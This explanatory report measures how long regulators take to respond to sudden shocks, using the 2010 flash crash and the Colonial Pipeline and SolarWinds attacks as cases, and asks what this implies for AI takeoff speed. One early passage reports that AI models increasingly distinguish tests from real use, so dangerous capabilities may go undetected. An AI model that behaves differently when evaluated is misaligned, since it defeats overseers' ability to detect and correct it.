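# How long regulators take to respond to sudden technological shocks, and what that implies for AI takeoff speed

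## What is being timed, and when the clock starts and stops

Regulatory latency is the time between a shock, such as an accident or the release of a new product, and an official response to it. Any measurement of it must specify the response, because one shock can draw several, sometimes years apart. On 6 May 2010, in what traders call the flash crash, US share prices fell by nearly 10 percent and recovered almost all of the loss within 37 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, approved its first new rules 35 days later, on 10 June. They required exchanges to pause trading in certain stocks when the price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes (SEC 2010). Regulators also wanted a single record of trading across all US markets, because they had struggled to piece together what had happened. That record became fully operational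 on 31 May 2024, about 14 years after the crash, according to Sherwood News' *The SEC’s state-of-the-art market monitoring system is fully operational*.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI passes from roughly human-level or economically important ability to far beyond it. It is usually given in months or years, but that figure alone doesn't show whether anyone in authority could act before the takeoff was over. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Anyone who calls a takeoff fast or slow therefore needs a measured regulatory response time to compare it with.

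### The four dates

Most cases become comparable once they have the same four dates.

| Date | What it marks | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| The event | The day of the shock itself | Earlier warnings that it could happen |
| First binding act | The earliest official step that someone was legally obliged to obey, often temporary | Statements, hearings, consultations, proposals |
| Permanent rule | Adoption of a statute, regulation or standard, with no expiry date, to deal with the problem | Drafts, pilots, emergency orders |
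| Rule in operation | The day from which authorities apply the permanent rule and can enforce it | Adoption with a later start date |

The second and third dates differ because an authority can often impose a provisional measure first. The SEC (2010) was still calling the trading pauses a "pilot program" when it extended them to more stocks in September 2010.

Adoption and operation can be much further apart. The SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the trading record, in July 2012. The rule left the exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies to write the plan for the system, and the SEC did not approve that plan until 15 November 2016, according to its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017). The date the system came into operation depends on which part of it had to be working. SIFMA's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)* dates full implementation of the transaction database to December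 2021. Sherwood News counts to May 2024, 29 months later, when the deadline for reporting customer information passed.

Official documents can also give different dates for the same event. The SEC's timeline dates the adoption of Rule 613 to 18 July 2012, while an exchange's filing in the Federal Register (2026) dates it to 11 July. The difference of a week hardly matters in an interval of 26 months, but it would be a fifth of a 35-day interval.

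### Why an announcement does not stop the clock

The SEC proposed Rule 613 on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, but brokers didn't have to report anything new for years. Counting the proposal as a response would make the slowest part of the episode the fastest. The same applies to a proposal that is open now. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over running the trading record from the exchanges, with comments due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The exchanges keep their existing duties until the Commission adopts a change.

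Timing a response therefore requires a test stated in advance. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) sets one for AI that controls robots and other physical machines. It counts a response as "substantive" when the response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded scheme to help people adjust, or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations alone do not count.

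That test is close to the "first binding act" in the table, but it also counts the opening of a formal review, which can run for years and end without a rule. On a generous reading, the proposal of 26 May 2010 would pass. The test also counts help as well as orders, so a retraining fund would qualify because it may reach the workers Liu is concerned about, even if it obliges no company to do anything. For a fast-moving hazard, the table's stricter test seems better, since what matters is whether anybody had to stop or change what they were doing.

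The stricter test also has a weakness, because a duty to file a form and an order to shut down a system are both binding, and the date alone does not distinguish them. The date of the first binding act is best read as the earliest point at which a response *could* have had legal effect. It does not show whether the response dealt with the problem.

### Choosing the start date

Moving the start of an interval can change the result as much as moving the end. The Sherwood News article describes the trading record both as a 14-year undertaking, counting from the crash, and as a "12-year slog", counting from the rule of July 2012.

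There are at least four plausible places to start:

- **First feasibility**, the day the technology could first have done the harm. This makes almost any authority look slow, because it counts years in which nothing had gone wrong. For AI it may still be the right choice in some cases, since a takeoff would run from the existence of a capability, whether or not the public had heard of it.
- **First harm**, the day somebody was actually hurt or lost money. The interval then includes any time during which the authority had no idea.
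- **First official notice**, the day the authority learned of the harm. This is the fairest measure of how quickly officials act on what they know, but it flatters an authority that does not look.
- **First scandal**, the day the harm became widely known. Newspapers make this one easy to date. It often comes late, which makes for a short latency.

The last three are often years apart, but in the flash crash they fell on the same afternoon, which is largely why its timing is so clear.

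The detection lag is the time between a harm or capability existing and an authority knowing of it. A latency counted from first harm includes both this lag and the time the authority then took to respond. It helps to report the two separately because they have different remedies. In an insider-trading case from the same market, a trader at a large US asset manager spent six years tipping off an accomplice about upcoming big trades, and the two made roughly $47 million, Sherwood News reports. SEC staff identified the suspicious trades by analysing the new trading record. The latency is at least six years if counted from the first illicit trade, but a count that starts when SEC staff noticed the trades leaves out those six years.

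*The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists "mean time to detect" and "mean time to respond" as distinct measures that people who run AI systems already use. Liu similarly divides the delay across a whole economy into an "observational lag", which ends when deployment and its effects become reliably visible, and an "institutional lag", which starts once someone has verified the signal. Liu cautions that regulators may respond quickly to everything they can see and still be far behind if companies report only a small share of what they deploy.

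For advanced AI, the lag between a capability existing and a government detecting it could be considerable, and the government may never detect it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, and that developers keep much of what they learn from their own testing private. They also report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed before release.

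### Harms that have no date

Some harms have no clear start date, so the person measuring a regulator's response has to choose when the clock starts. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new hazards, the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete and immediate, while its harms are typically diffuse and delayed. The article's example of late control is car exhaust, which no one began to clean up until millions of dirty cars were on the road. The clock for exhaust could start with any of those cars, or with any winter of bad air.

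Liu describes a warehouse where robots take over moving goods around the building while the staff go on picking and packing. Everyone still has a job, so employment statistics don't show that the work, the hours and perhaps the wages have changed. Liu suggests creating a start date artificially. For example, a review might start automatically when the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent within a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10 percent. Liu offers these numbers as an illustration and has not tested them. Still, a threshold fixed in advance is useful for timing because it gives a gradual change a date from which to measure the response. Without one, an estimate of the latency for a slow harm should give figures from more than one start date and label each. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 35 days for the flash crash, because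 they measure something different.

### Cases still open, and cases nobody remembers

In May 2020, ten years after the flash crash, the full trading record was still unfinished. A researcher who stopped collecting data then would have had to record the latency as "more than ten years". Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that observation ended before the response came, so only a minimum latency is known.

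Leaving out shocks that have not yet drawn a response makes institutions look much faster than they are. In an invented example of five shocks, three drew a binding response after 2, 4 and 6 months, and two had drawn none when the study ended at 60 months. The average of the three finished cases is 4 months. Counting the two open cases at their minimum of 60 months raises the average to at least 26.4 months. The median is safer here. It is 6 months however long the open cases take, because both have already lasted longer than the other three. If three of the five were open, we would know only that the median was at least 60 months.

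A related problem is harder to fix because it affects which shocks get onto the list. The flash crash has a name partly because Congress held hearings on it and the SEC wrote rules. A comparable fault that led to no hearing or rule would be difficult to find today, and few people would think to include it. Famous shocks therefore tend to be ones that got a response. This probably biases the latencies downwards, though not uniformly, since a shock can also be remembered for a slow response. It is better to list the shocks first, from a source compiled without regard to how governments responded, and then look for the responses. Well-known cases can still show how a response unfolds and that a given speed is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often responses happen at that speed.

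### Two older ideas about law and technology

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the period between an innovation and the adjustment it makes necessary. The idea stayed popular into the 1950s even though critics attacked it as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*. The critics had a point, since somebody has to decide when adjustment is complete. The modern version is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), the directors of the "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University, presented it at book length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's chapter argues that technology is accelerating and that legislatures, agencies and courts have grown slower to react. One of its examples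 is a US air-pollution statute in which Congress tied the states' obligations to the existing ozone standard, even though the same statute required the environmental regulator to keep revising that standard. Marchant supports the claim about technology with growth curves, such as the regular doubling of computing power, but supports the claim about law mainly with examples. A doubling time also can't be subtracted from the months an agency needs to write a rule. Testing the pacing claim requires intervals with start and end dates for both the technology and the law.

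David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the other idea its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge drew mainly on the 1960s and 1970s, especially nuclear power and the major sources of pollution, along with the history of the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that later decades refute the bleakest reading of his idea. Civil aviation has become very safe, and regulators have often controlled new technologies well when the way they caused harm was already familiar, as with emissions from burning fuel. The same article finds control hardest where the mechanism of harm is new, where the danger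 depends on how people behave, or where the capability itself is broad and poorly defined, as it is with general-purpose AI. It adds that letting regulation catch up afterwards works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A short latency therefore does not prove that a response was good. The SEC approved its trading pauses 35 days after the crash, before regulators had explained what caused it. According to Sherwood News, the explanation they gave some months later turned out to be wrong.

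## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

### What happened that afternoon

Prices fell first in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on a single exchange in Chicago. Standing orders to buy it had been falling all day. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a 2010 speech by Gregg Berman, then an SEC adviser, put them at about 100,000 contracts in the morning and fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

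At 2:32 p.m. New York time a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. It used a program set to make up 9 percent of trading volume, according to the official report as quoted by TraderPlanet. The program had no price or time limit, so it sold faster as trading grew heavier. By 2:40 standing orders to buy had shrunk to 15,000 contracts, and some four minutes later to about 1,000. The E-Mini lost 5 percent in five minutes. So did SPY, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a stock) that follows the same index.

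At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market rose.

The worst minutes for individual shares came after that, when the futures were already recovering. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, was down 23 percent in one minute and 36 percent in the next, then rose more than 25 percent in five minutes. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of moments before, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down a little over 9 percent at its lowest. It closed down 347 points, or about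 3 percent (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

The speed came from high-frequency trading, in which computer programs place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second, usually for a tiny gain on each trade. Berman reported that 17 high-frequency trading firms accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the dollar volume that day, about their usual share. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 the firms became net sellers, roughly in line with the rest of the market, and afterwards they traded far less. He concluded that they had joined the wave of selling rather than started it.

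He interviewed traders and found, to the investigators' surprise, that many firms had stopped trading because rapid price moves had triggered their internal risk limits or because they suspected that their data was wrong. These firms' own trading pauses took effect at different moments and left sell orders with almost no buyers.

### Why the existing halt did not trigger

US exchanges already had a market-wide trading halt, which applied when the Dow fell 10, 20 or 30 percent from a level that the New York Stock Exchange set each quarter. They had adopted it in October 1988, a year after an earlier crash, and it had stopped trading only once, in 1997, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012).

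On 6 May the Dow's fall stopped just short of the first of those thresholds. Even a full 10 percent fall would not have halted trading at 2:45 p.m., because the rule at the time required a 20 percent fall after 2:30. The rule also depended only on the index, so the collapse of a few hundred individual securities could not trigger it.

An exchange could also halt trading in a single stock, but other exchanges could keep trading it. According to the SEC's investor guide *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, trading in some stocks therefore stopped on one exchange but continued elsewhere, sometimes at drastically lower prices.

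### Trading pauses in 35 days

SEC chair Mary Schapiro called the heads of the exchanges to a meeting straight after the crash. On 18 May, day 12, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In his account of the inquiry, Berman said the report contained facts but "no real explanations". Two days later, the SEC was working out trading pauses with the exchanges while still looking for the cause. It approved the pauses on 10 June and expected exchanges to begin using them as early as the next morning.

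Drafting the rules caused little delay because SEC staff asked the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to propose them. Those bodies ran the trading systems and knew what the systems could do. The SEC needed no new statute, since it already had standing authority (a power held before a shock) to approve changes to exchange rules.

The first version was also limited to S&P 500 stocks, to the hours between 9:45 a.m. and 3:35 p.m., and to the period ending 10 December 2010, so an error in it would have been fairly easy to correct. A pause gives buyers five minutes to come back whatever drove them away, so the SEC could act without knowing why prices had fallen. The joint report on the causes appeared on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 147 days after the crash and 112 days after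 the SEC approved the pauses.

The new rule mainly made trading pauses uniform. Once the exchange that listed a stock paused it, every other US market had to pause it too.

Extending the pauses took longer than creating them. On 30 June the SEC (2010) proposed extending them to the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies, and some exchange-traded funds. The public had ten days to comment after formal publication, but the SEC did not approve the extension until 10 September, 72 days after announcing the proposal and 127 days after the crash. It also approved fixed thresholds for cancelling erroneous trades that day. In May the exchanges had cancelled only trades more than 60 percent away from the earlier price, using a process that was not transparent to traders.

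The pauses began as a six-month pilot but were still running two years later, in mid-2012. They were then due to expire on 31 July of that year, according to White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules*.

### Price bands, and how they have performed

The first pauses were flawed because a single mistaken trade at a wild price could trigger one. The exchanges replaced them with limit up-limit down, which prevents such trades by keeping each stock within a band around its recent average price. The band is 5 percent either way for the largest stocks and 10 percent for most others. If trading cannot take place inside the band for more than 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. The bands double in width around the opening and the close, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*.

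The SEC approved the bands on 31 May 2012, almost 25 months after the crash. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012) gives 4 February 2013 as the planned start of a one-year pilot. The exchanges began on 8 April 2013, and the SEC did not make the bands permanent until April 2019. The same 2012 package recalibrated the market-wide halt, which now stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent.

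The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day, most of them exchange-traded funds. Unlike in 2010, no one had to cancel thousands of trades at a penny. But some large funds still fell by more than a third while the shares they held fell much less. The pauses probably contributed, because a dealer cannot easily price a fund when trading in some of its holdings keeps stopping. The market as a whole never reached the 7 percent threshold.

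The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Each time, all US stock markets stopped together for 15 minutes. The mechanism worked as designed, almost ten years after the crash that prompted its redesign. It is harder to tell whether the halts improved prices, because we can't observe the same days without them. The S&P 500 still closed 12 percent down on 16 March, but investors were responding to real news, and a halt is not meant to prevent that kind of fall.

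### The audit trail

Most of the difficulty in reconstructing the crash came from the share data. The CFTC assembled the complete E-Mini data in a few weeks, because the contract trades on one exchange. Each stock exchange had its own formats and databases, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months, until mid-August, to merge them. Berman said in a speech that October that he could have given it months earlier if there had been a single record.

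The record is officially called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Rule 613, which ordered it, has two adoption dates in official documents. The commissioners voted on 11 July 2012, by three to two according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), and the SEC (2012) announced the result the same day. The written release is dated 18 July. The rule was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 1 August and took effect on 1 October. The date of the vote is the better one for measuring response time, because that is when the SEC made its decision.

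The system became fully operational 168 months after the crash, if the count ends in May 2024. The SEC took 26 months to adopt the rule and another 52 to approve a plan for the system. The last reporting deadline came 90 months after that. Most of the delay therefore came after the SEC adopted the rule, when newspaper readers would have thought it had already responded.

Cost shaped the rule from the start. The 2010 proposal required firms to report every order in real time, and the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $4 billion to create. Some of the 56 commenters worried about the expense, and others about the privacy of the data. The SEC's final rule (2012) dropped real-time reporting, gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, and postponed the full analysis of costs and benefits until there was a plan for the system.

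The exchanges and FINRA, which were to design the system, had 270 days from the rule's publication to submit a plan, which would have meant late April 2013. They filed one on 30 September 2014, 17 months after that, and replaced it in February 2015. The SEC added to the delay by taking 14 months to publish the replacement for comment. Sherwood News reports that critics saw conflicts of interest in the arrangement. FINRA ran the older system that the new one would displace, and the exchanges and brokers would have to pay for the new one, so none of them had much reason to hurry.

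Building the audit trail was also difficult in itself. Thousands of firms had to synchronise their clocks closely enough to put orders in sequence. The exchanges chose a contractor, Thesys Technologies, in January 2017 and replaced it with FINRA in February 2019. Under the 2012 timetable, even the smallest brokers would have been reporting by November 2019. The last deadline fell four and a half years later, and the exchanges told the SEC that the system was complete on 15 July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

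The SEC later undid part of the finished work because a database that links every trade to a named person is an obvious target for thieves. It had already dropped the collection of Social Security numbers in March 2020. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual US investors, and in January 2026 it approved deleting those the system already held. Customer information was the part of the audit trail completed at the May 2024 deadline, so December 2021, when the transaction database was ready, is the better end date for the part that survives.

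In September 2023 the SEC approved a formula for dividing the cost of the audit trail between exchanges and brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued the next month. They argued that brokers would end up bearing the whole cost and that Congress had never authorised the audit trail. On 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the funding order and sent the matter back to the SEC (SEC, *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief*, 2025), but the database kept running.

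The consolidated audit trail cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. Trading had grown enormously. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, while the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. By November 2025 the exchanges had cut that year's budget to $188 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved further cuts worth an estimated $55 million to $73 million a year, according to its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026).

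Some of the savings come from giving regulators the data later. Since the order of September 2025, they normally receive fully linked records five days after a trade, whereas under the plan they would have had a first version by noon the next day. They can ask for a faster version after a major event. Five days is still much shorter than the three months of 2010, and that comparison is probably the fairest measure of what the project achieved.

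Legis1 reports that the SEC proposed in November 2026 to run the system itself, with Congress paying for it. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA blames the overruns on the old funding and governance. SIFMA lobbies for the firms that have been paying, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates give the conclusion some support.

### Price events faster than human response

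Some market events are too fast for any human response. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for them in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, revised version published 2013), using prices from several US exchanges between 2006 and 2011, recorded to the millisecond. They defined a crash as a stock's price ticking down at least ten times in a row and falling by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes.

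The pattern of events changed abruptly below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as the point below which only machines are trading with one another. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that she is in trouble.

Liquidity, the supply of standing orders to trade against, may matter more than speed in causing such events. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared them across several years and found that liquidity played the dominant role. If so, a sub-second crash resembles the afternoon of 6 May on a small scale, with too few buyers when the selling comes. Henrichs and colleagues agree that algorithmic trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene.

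Markets have no controller who acts in real time, as Johnson and colleagues point out, so protection depends on rules chosen beforehand rather than on an authority reacting faster. For example, the designers of the five-second pause in the E-Mini had already settled what would trigger it and how long it would last, so on the day nobody had to notice the crash, understand it or agree on what to do. The pause came about five minutes after the steep fall began. The SEC's response took 35 days because the equivalent rules for single stocks had not yet been decided. Once they were in place, a sharp fall in a covered stock could trigger a pause within a few minutes.

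The five-second pause is not a proven cure. Futures recovered after it, but trading in individual shares then got much worse. A halt decided in advance also works only for the shocks its designers had in mind. The automatic market-wide halt introduced in 1988 was not triggered on 6 May, and traders' own automatic limits helped to empty the market because nobody had coordinated them. Even the present price bands would miss most of the events in the Johnson study, since a stock can lose 0.8 percent in half a second and remain well inside a 5 percent band.

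### The four dates

The trading pauses and the audit trail belong in separate columns because the pauses were meant to interrupt the next crash and the audit trail was meant to explain it. All intervals run from 6 May 2010, in days or completed months.

| Date | Trading pauses and price bands | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 6 May 2010 | 6 May 2010 |
| First binding act | 10 June 2010, SEC approves the pilot pauses: 35 days | 11 July 2012, SEC orders the exchanges and FINRA to submit a plan: 26 months |
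| Permanent rule | April 2019, SEC makes the price bands permanent: 107 months | 11 July 2012, the same vote: 26 months |
| Rule in operation | April 2019: 107 months (as a pilot from 8 April 2013: 35 months) | 31 May 2024, with customer data: 168 months (transactions alone, December 2021: about 139 months) |

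## The Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack of 2021

### The shutdown, and the rules before it

The Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf Coast to the eastern United States. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network. A criminal group called DarkSide had copied data and encrypted files, and demanded payment for the decryption key. The company did not know whether the malware could spread to the systems that control the flow of fuel, so by 6:10 a.m. staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin and restarted the line on 12 May, by which time panic buying had emptied filling stations across the Southeast. Deliveries took a few more days to recover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the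 shutdown lasted about a week and sped up regulation at several federal agencies.

The attackers had entered the network eight days earlier, on 29 April, through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The detection lag was short because the attackers had to reveal the attack to demand a ransom.

No federal rule required Colonial to have any particular defence against hackers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security. In 2007 Congress authorised it to regulate pipelines, but it relied on voluntary guidelines, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. The Congressional Research Service notes that TSA did not track which companies followed the guidelines, and critics called them unenforceable.

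TSA staff also visited companies to discuss their security, using a workbook of 150 questions. These visits were voluntary too. TSA (2026) puts the number at 21 a year, in an industry with more than 2,200 operators. The agency concentrates on the 100 largest, which move 85 percent of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids, but visiting all of them would still take almost five years at that rate.

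So TSA, like the SEC in 2010, already had authority to act when the attack came, but in 14 years it had not used it to impose cybersecurity rules on pipelines. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, cited an earlier Chinese campaign of intrusions into gas pipelines, between 2011 and 2013, in its notice on the second of the orders described below. The first binding response came 20 days after the ransom note, but about ten years after that campaign began.

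### Two directives in 80 days

TSA issued its first order, *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021), on 27 May, which took effect at 12:01 the next morning. The order applied to a company only if TSA had told it that its pipelines were critical. These companies had to report confirmed and potential cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another DHS agency, and name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour. They also had 30 days to review their defences and report any gaps, according to TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements critical pipeline* (2021).

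TSA's first directive was its first binding act, but it gathered information and did not require anyone to close the gaps it uncovered. The requirement to install defences came with the second directive, which took effect on 26 July (day 80), according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive*. The SEC's first binding act after the flash crash came later than TSA's, on day 35, but it changed how the markets worked almost at once. The SEC therefore imposed some protection sooner than TSA did, in 35 days rather than 80.

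TSA announced the second directive without releasing the text, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Urgently needed cybersecurity measures ordered for pipelines* reported, so outsiders could not judge it when it came out. Publishing a list of required defences could help attackers, but keeping it secret meant that independent engineers could not point out mistakes.

### How a directive skips notice and comment

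A US agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, publish the final version and then wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. This usually takes years. Congress lets TSA skip this process when the head of TSA decides that a directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security". The agency then issues the directive without a proposal, public comments or prior approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security, and it doesn't have to weigh the costs first.

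The Transportation Security Oversight Board, made up of officials from seven departments and agencies, reviews a directive after it takes effect. The directive lapses after 90 days unless the board ratifies it, in which case it can last up to a year. The board ratified the first pipeline directive on 3 July, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021). By then the directive had bound companies for five weeks, and their deadline for reporting any gaps had passed. The board ratified the second on 17 August.

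TSA has kept both directives in force by replacing them before they expire. It issued the fourth replacement of the first directive on 29 May 2024 and a new version of the second that July, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives*. The second directive had reached version F by 3 May 2025, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the security company Dragos. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways since the original two.

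TSA had to renew its emergency requirements every year, which left them open to legal challenge. It had used the same power to impose similar requirements on railways from October 2022, and two companies in the Canadian National group sued. They argued that an emergency is a definite and unforeseen event, such as a fire or a flood, and that a constant threat of hacking cannot be one. Two railway trade associations supported them, arguing that the emergency power should cover a discrete event for a limited period, because ordinary rulemaking makes an agency answer objections on the record and consider how a rule would affect small firms (ASLRRA and AAR, 2024).

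A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in August 2025 in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* (FindLaw). The statute requires only that TSA has determined that it must act immediately, and presidents have kept some national emergencies going for decades, including one over Iran since 1979. The judges conceded that the railways' definition had "intuitive appeal", but they also gave weight to the board's repeated ratifications and to the courts' habit of deferring to the executive on national security. Rao (2026), writing for another appeals court, upheld emergency cybersecurity requirements that TSA had imposed on airports under a separate power.

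The railways lost their legal challenge, but they had a point about how TSA's power to issue directives works in practice. The judges thought directives were probably the wrong way to run an elaborate compliance programme permanently. They were reassured that TSA had proposed a permanent rule and closed the comment period. They expected the rule soon, but TSA still had not finished it ten months later.

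### What the industry objected to, and what TSA changed

The second directive prescribed specific measures. ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators* reports that oil and gas groups complained it ignored differences in how pipelines run and use technology. A measure that protects one company's network could disrupt another's. An office computer can install an update overnight and restart, but a device that controls pumps or valves may run for years without a break, and an operator may have to test the update or interrupt the flow before installing it.

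TSA (2022) announced a rewritten version on 21 July 2022, 14 months after the attack. The new version specified results and let each company propose how to achieve them. One was network segmentation, which means separating office computers from control systems so that one can keep running if the other is infected. This was directly relevant to the Colonial attack, in which a problem with office computers stopped the flow of fuel.

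Under this approach, a company writes a plan, TSA approves it, and inspectors check whether the company follows it. TSA wrote the new version with extensive input from the industry, in effect holding the consultation it had skipped the year before. By then, the companies could comment on requirements they had tried to meet.

The plans were slow to win approval. Companies often had to revise and resubmit the ones they wrote between 2021 and 2023 because they were unsure what TSA wanted and in how much detail. TSA resolved this in one-to-one meetings, and by January 2026 every covered operator had an approved plan. TSA also underestimated the work involved in the yearly assessment plan and report, which it first expected to take 40 hours. It raised the estimate to 160 after trying out the requirements with operators. Only three companies took part, so the new estimate is also rough, but TSA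 might have found an error of that size before anyone had to comply if it had held a comment period.

### The permanent rule

TSA began asking for views on a permanent rule in 2022 and published its proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, on 7 November 2024, 42 months after the attack. The rule would cover about 293 operators, of which 115 run pipelines and the rest run railways, public transport and long-distance buses. TSA estimates that it would cost $2.14 billion over ten years. Comments closed on 5 February 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSA had still not adopted the rule in late June 2026, and the Trump administration's order to reduce regulatory burdens could delay it further or narrow it.

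The directives probably reduce the pressure to finish the proposed rule. As long as TSA can renew them each year, operators of the largest pipelines have to meet similar requirements anyway, and no official has to answer for a gap. The directives are less durable than a rule, since their requirements would end if TSA let a directive lapse or the board declined to ratify one.

The Coast Guard issued a permanent rule in less time. It published cybersecurity requirements for ships and ports on 17 January 2025, 44 months after the Colonial attack, and they took effect that July. Its job was easier in one respect, because it was adding duties for ships and port facilities that already had to keep security plans under a 2002 law. Even so, companies have until July 2027 to submit their cybersecurity plans.

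### SolarWinds, and 15 months unnoticed

Five months before the Colonial attack, the US government learned of an intrusion by hackers who had good reason to stay hidden. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence broke into SolarWinds and hid code in an Orion update, which gave them a way into the networks of customers who installed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, including several federal departments. The security company FireEye discovered the hidden code while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools, and published its findings on 13 December 2020.

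SolarWinds traced the first access to its systems to 4 September 2019, which makes the detection lag 466 days, or about 15 months. Its chief executive later said the intruders may have been looking around as early as January 2019, which would make the lag almost two years. Measured from 26 March 2020, when customers could first download the infected update, the lag was 262 days.

CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 on the day FireEye published, telling federal civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected Orion products at once. It could do this because it already had the power to give such orders to agencies, though not to private companies. Officials were unaware of the intrusion for more than 15 months, then took less than a day to act. Detecting the hackers in half the time would have brought the directive forward by more than seven months, while a faster response from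 CISA could have saved a few hours at most.

President Biden signed a broader executive order on cybersecurity on 12 May 2021, five days after the Colonial shutdown. Officials had been drafting it for months because of the SolarWinds breach, discovered 150 days before the signing, so the five-day gap does not show how quickly the government responded to Colonial. The order told federal agencies to adopt stronger login checks and encryption, and started work on security standards for software that the government buys. It placed no duties on pipeline companies as such.

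### The incident-reporting law

FireEye reported the SolarWinds intrusion to the government voluntarily. A company could generally keep an attack quiet, because CISA had no power to make private companies report one. Only Congress could change that. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on 15 March 2022, 15 months after the SolarWinds intrusion was discovered and 312 days after the Colonial attack. Under the act, companies in critical industries will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

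The reporting requirement is not yet in force, because Congress left CISA to write the rule on who must report and which incidents are serious enough to count. Congress gave the agency two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). That timetable was about four times as long as Congress took to pass the Act after the Colonial attack.

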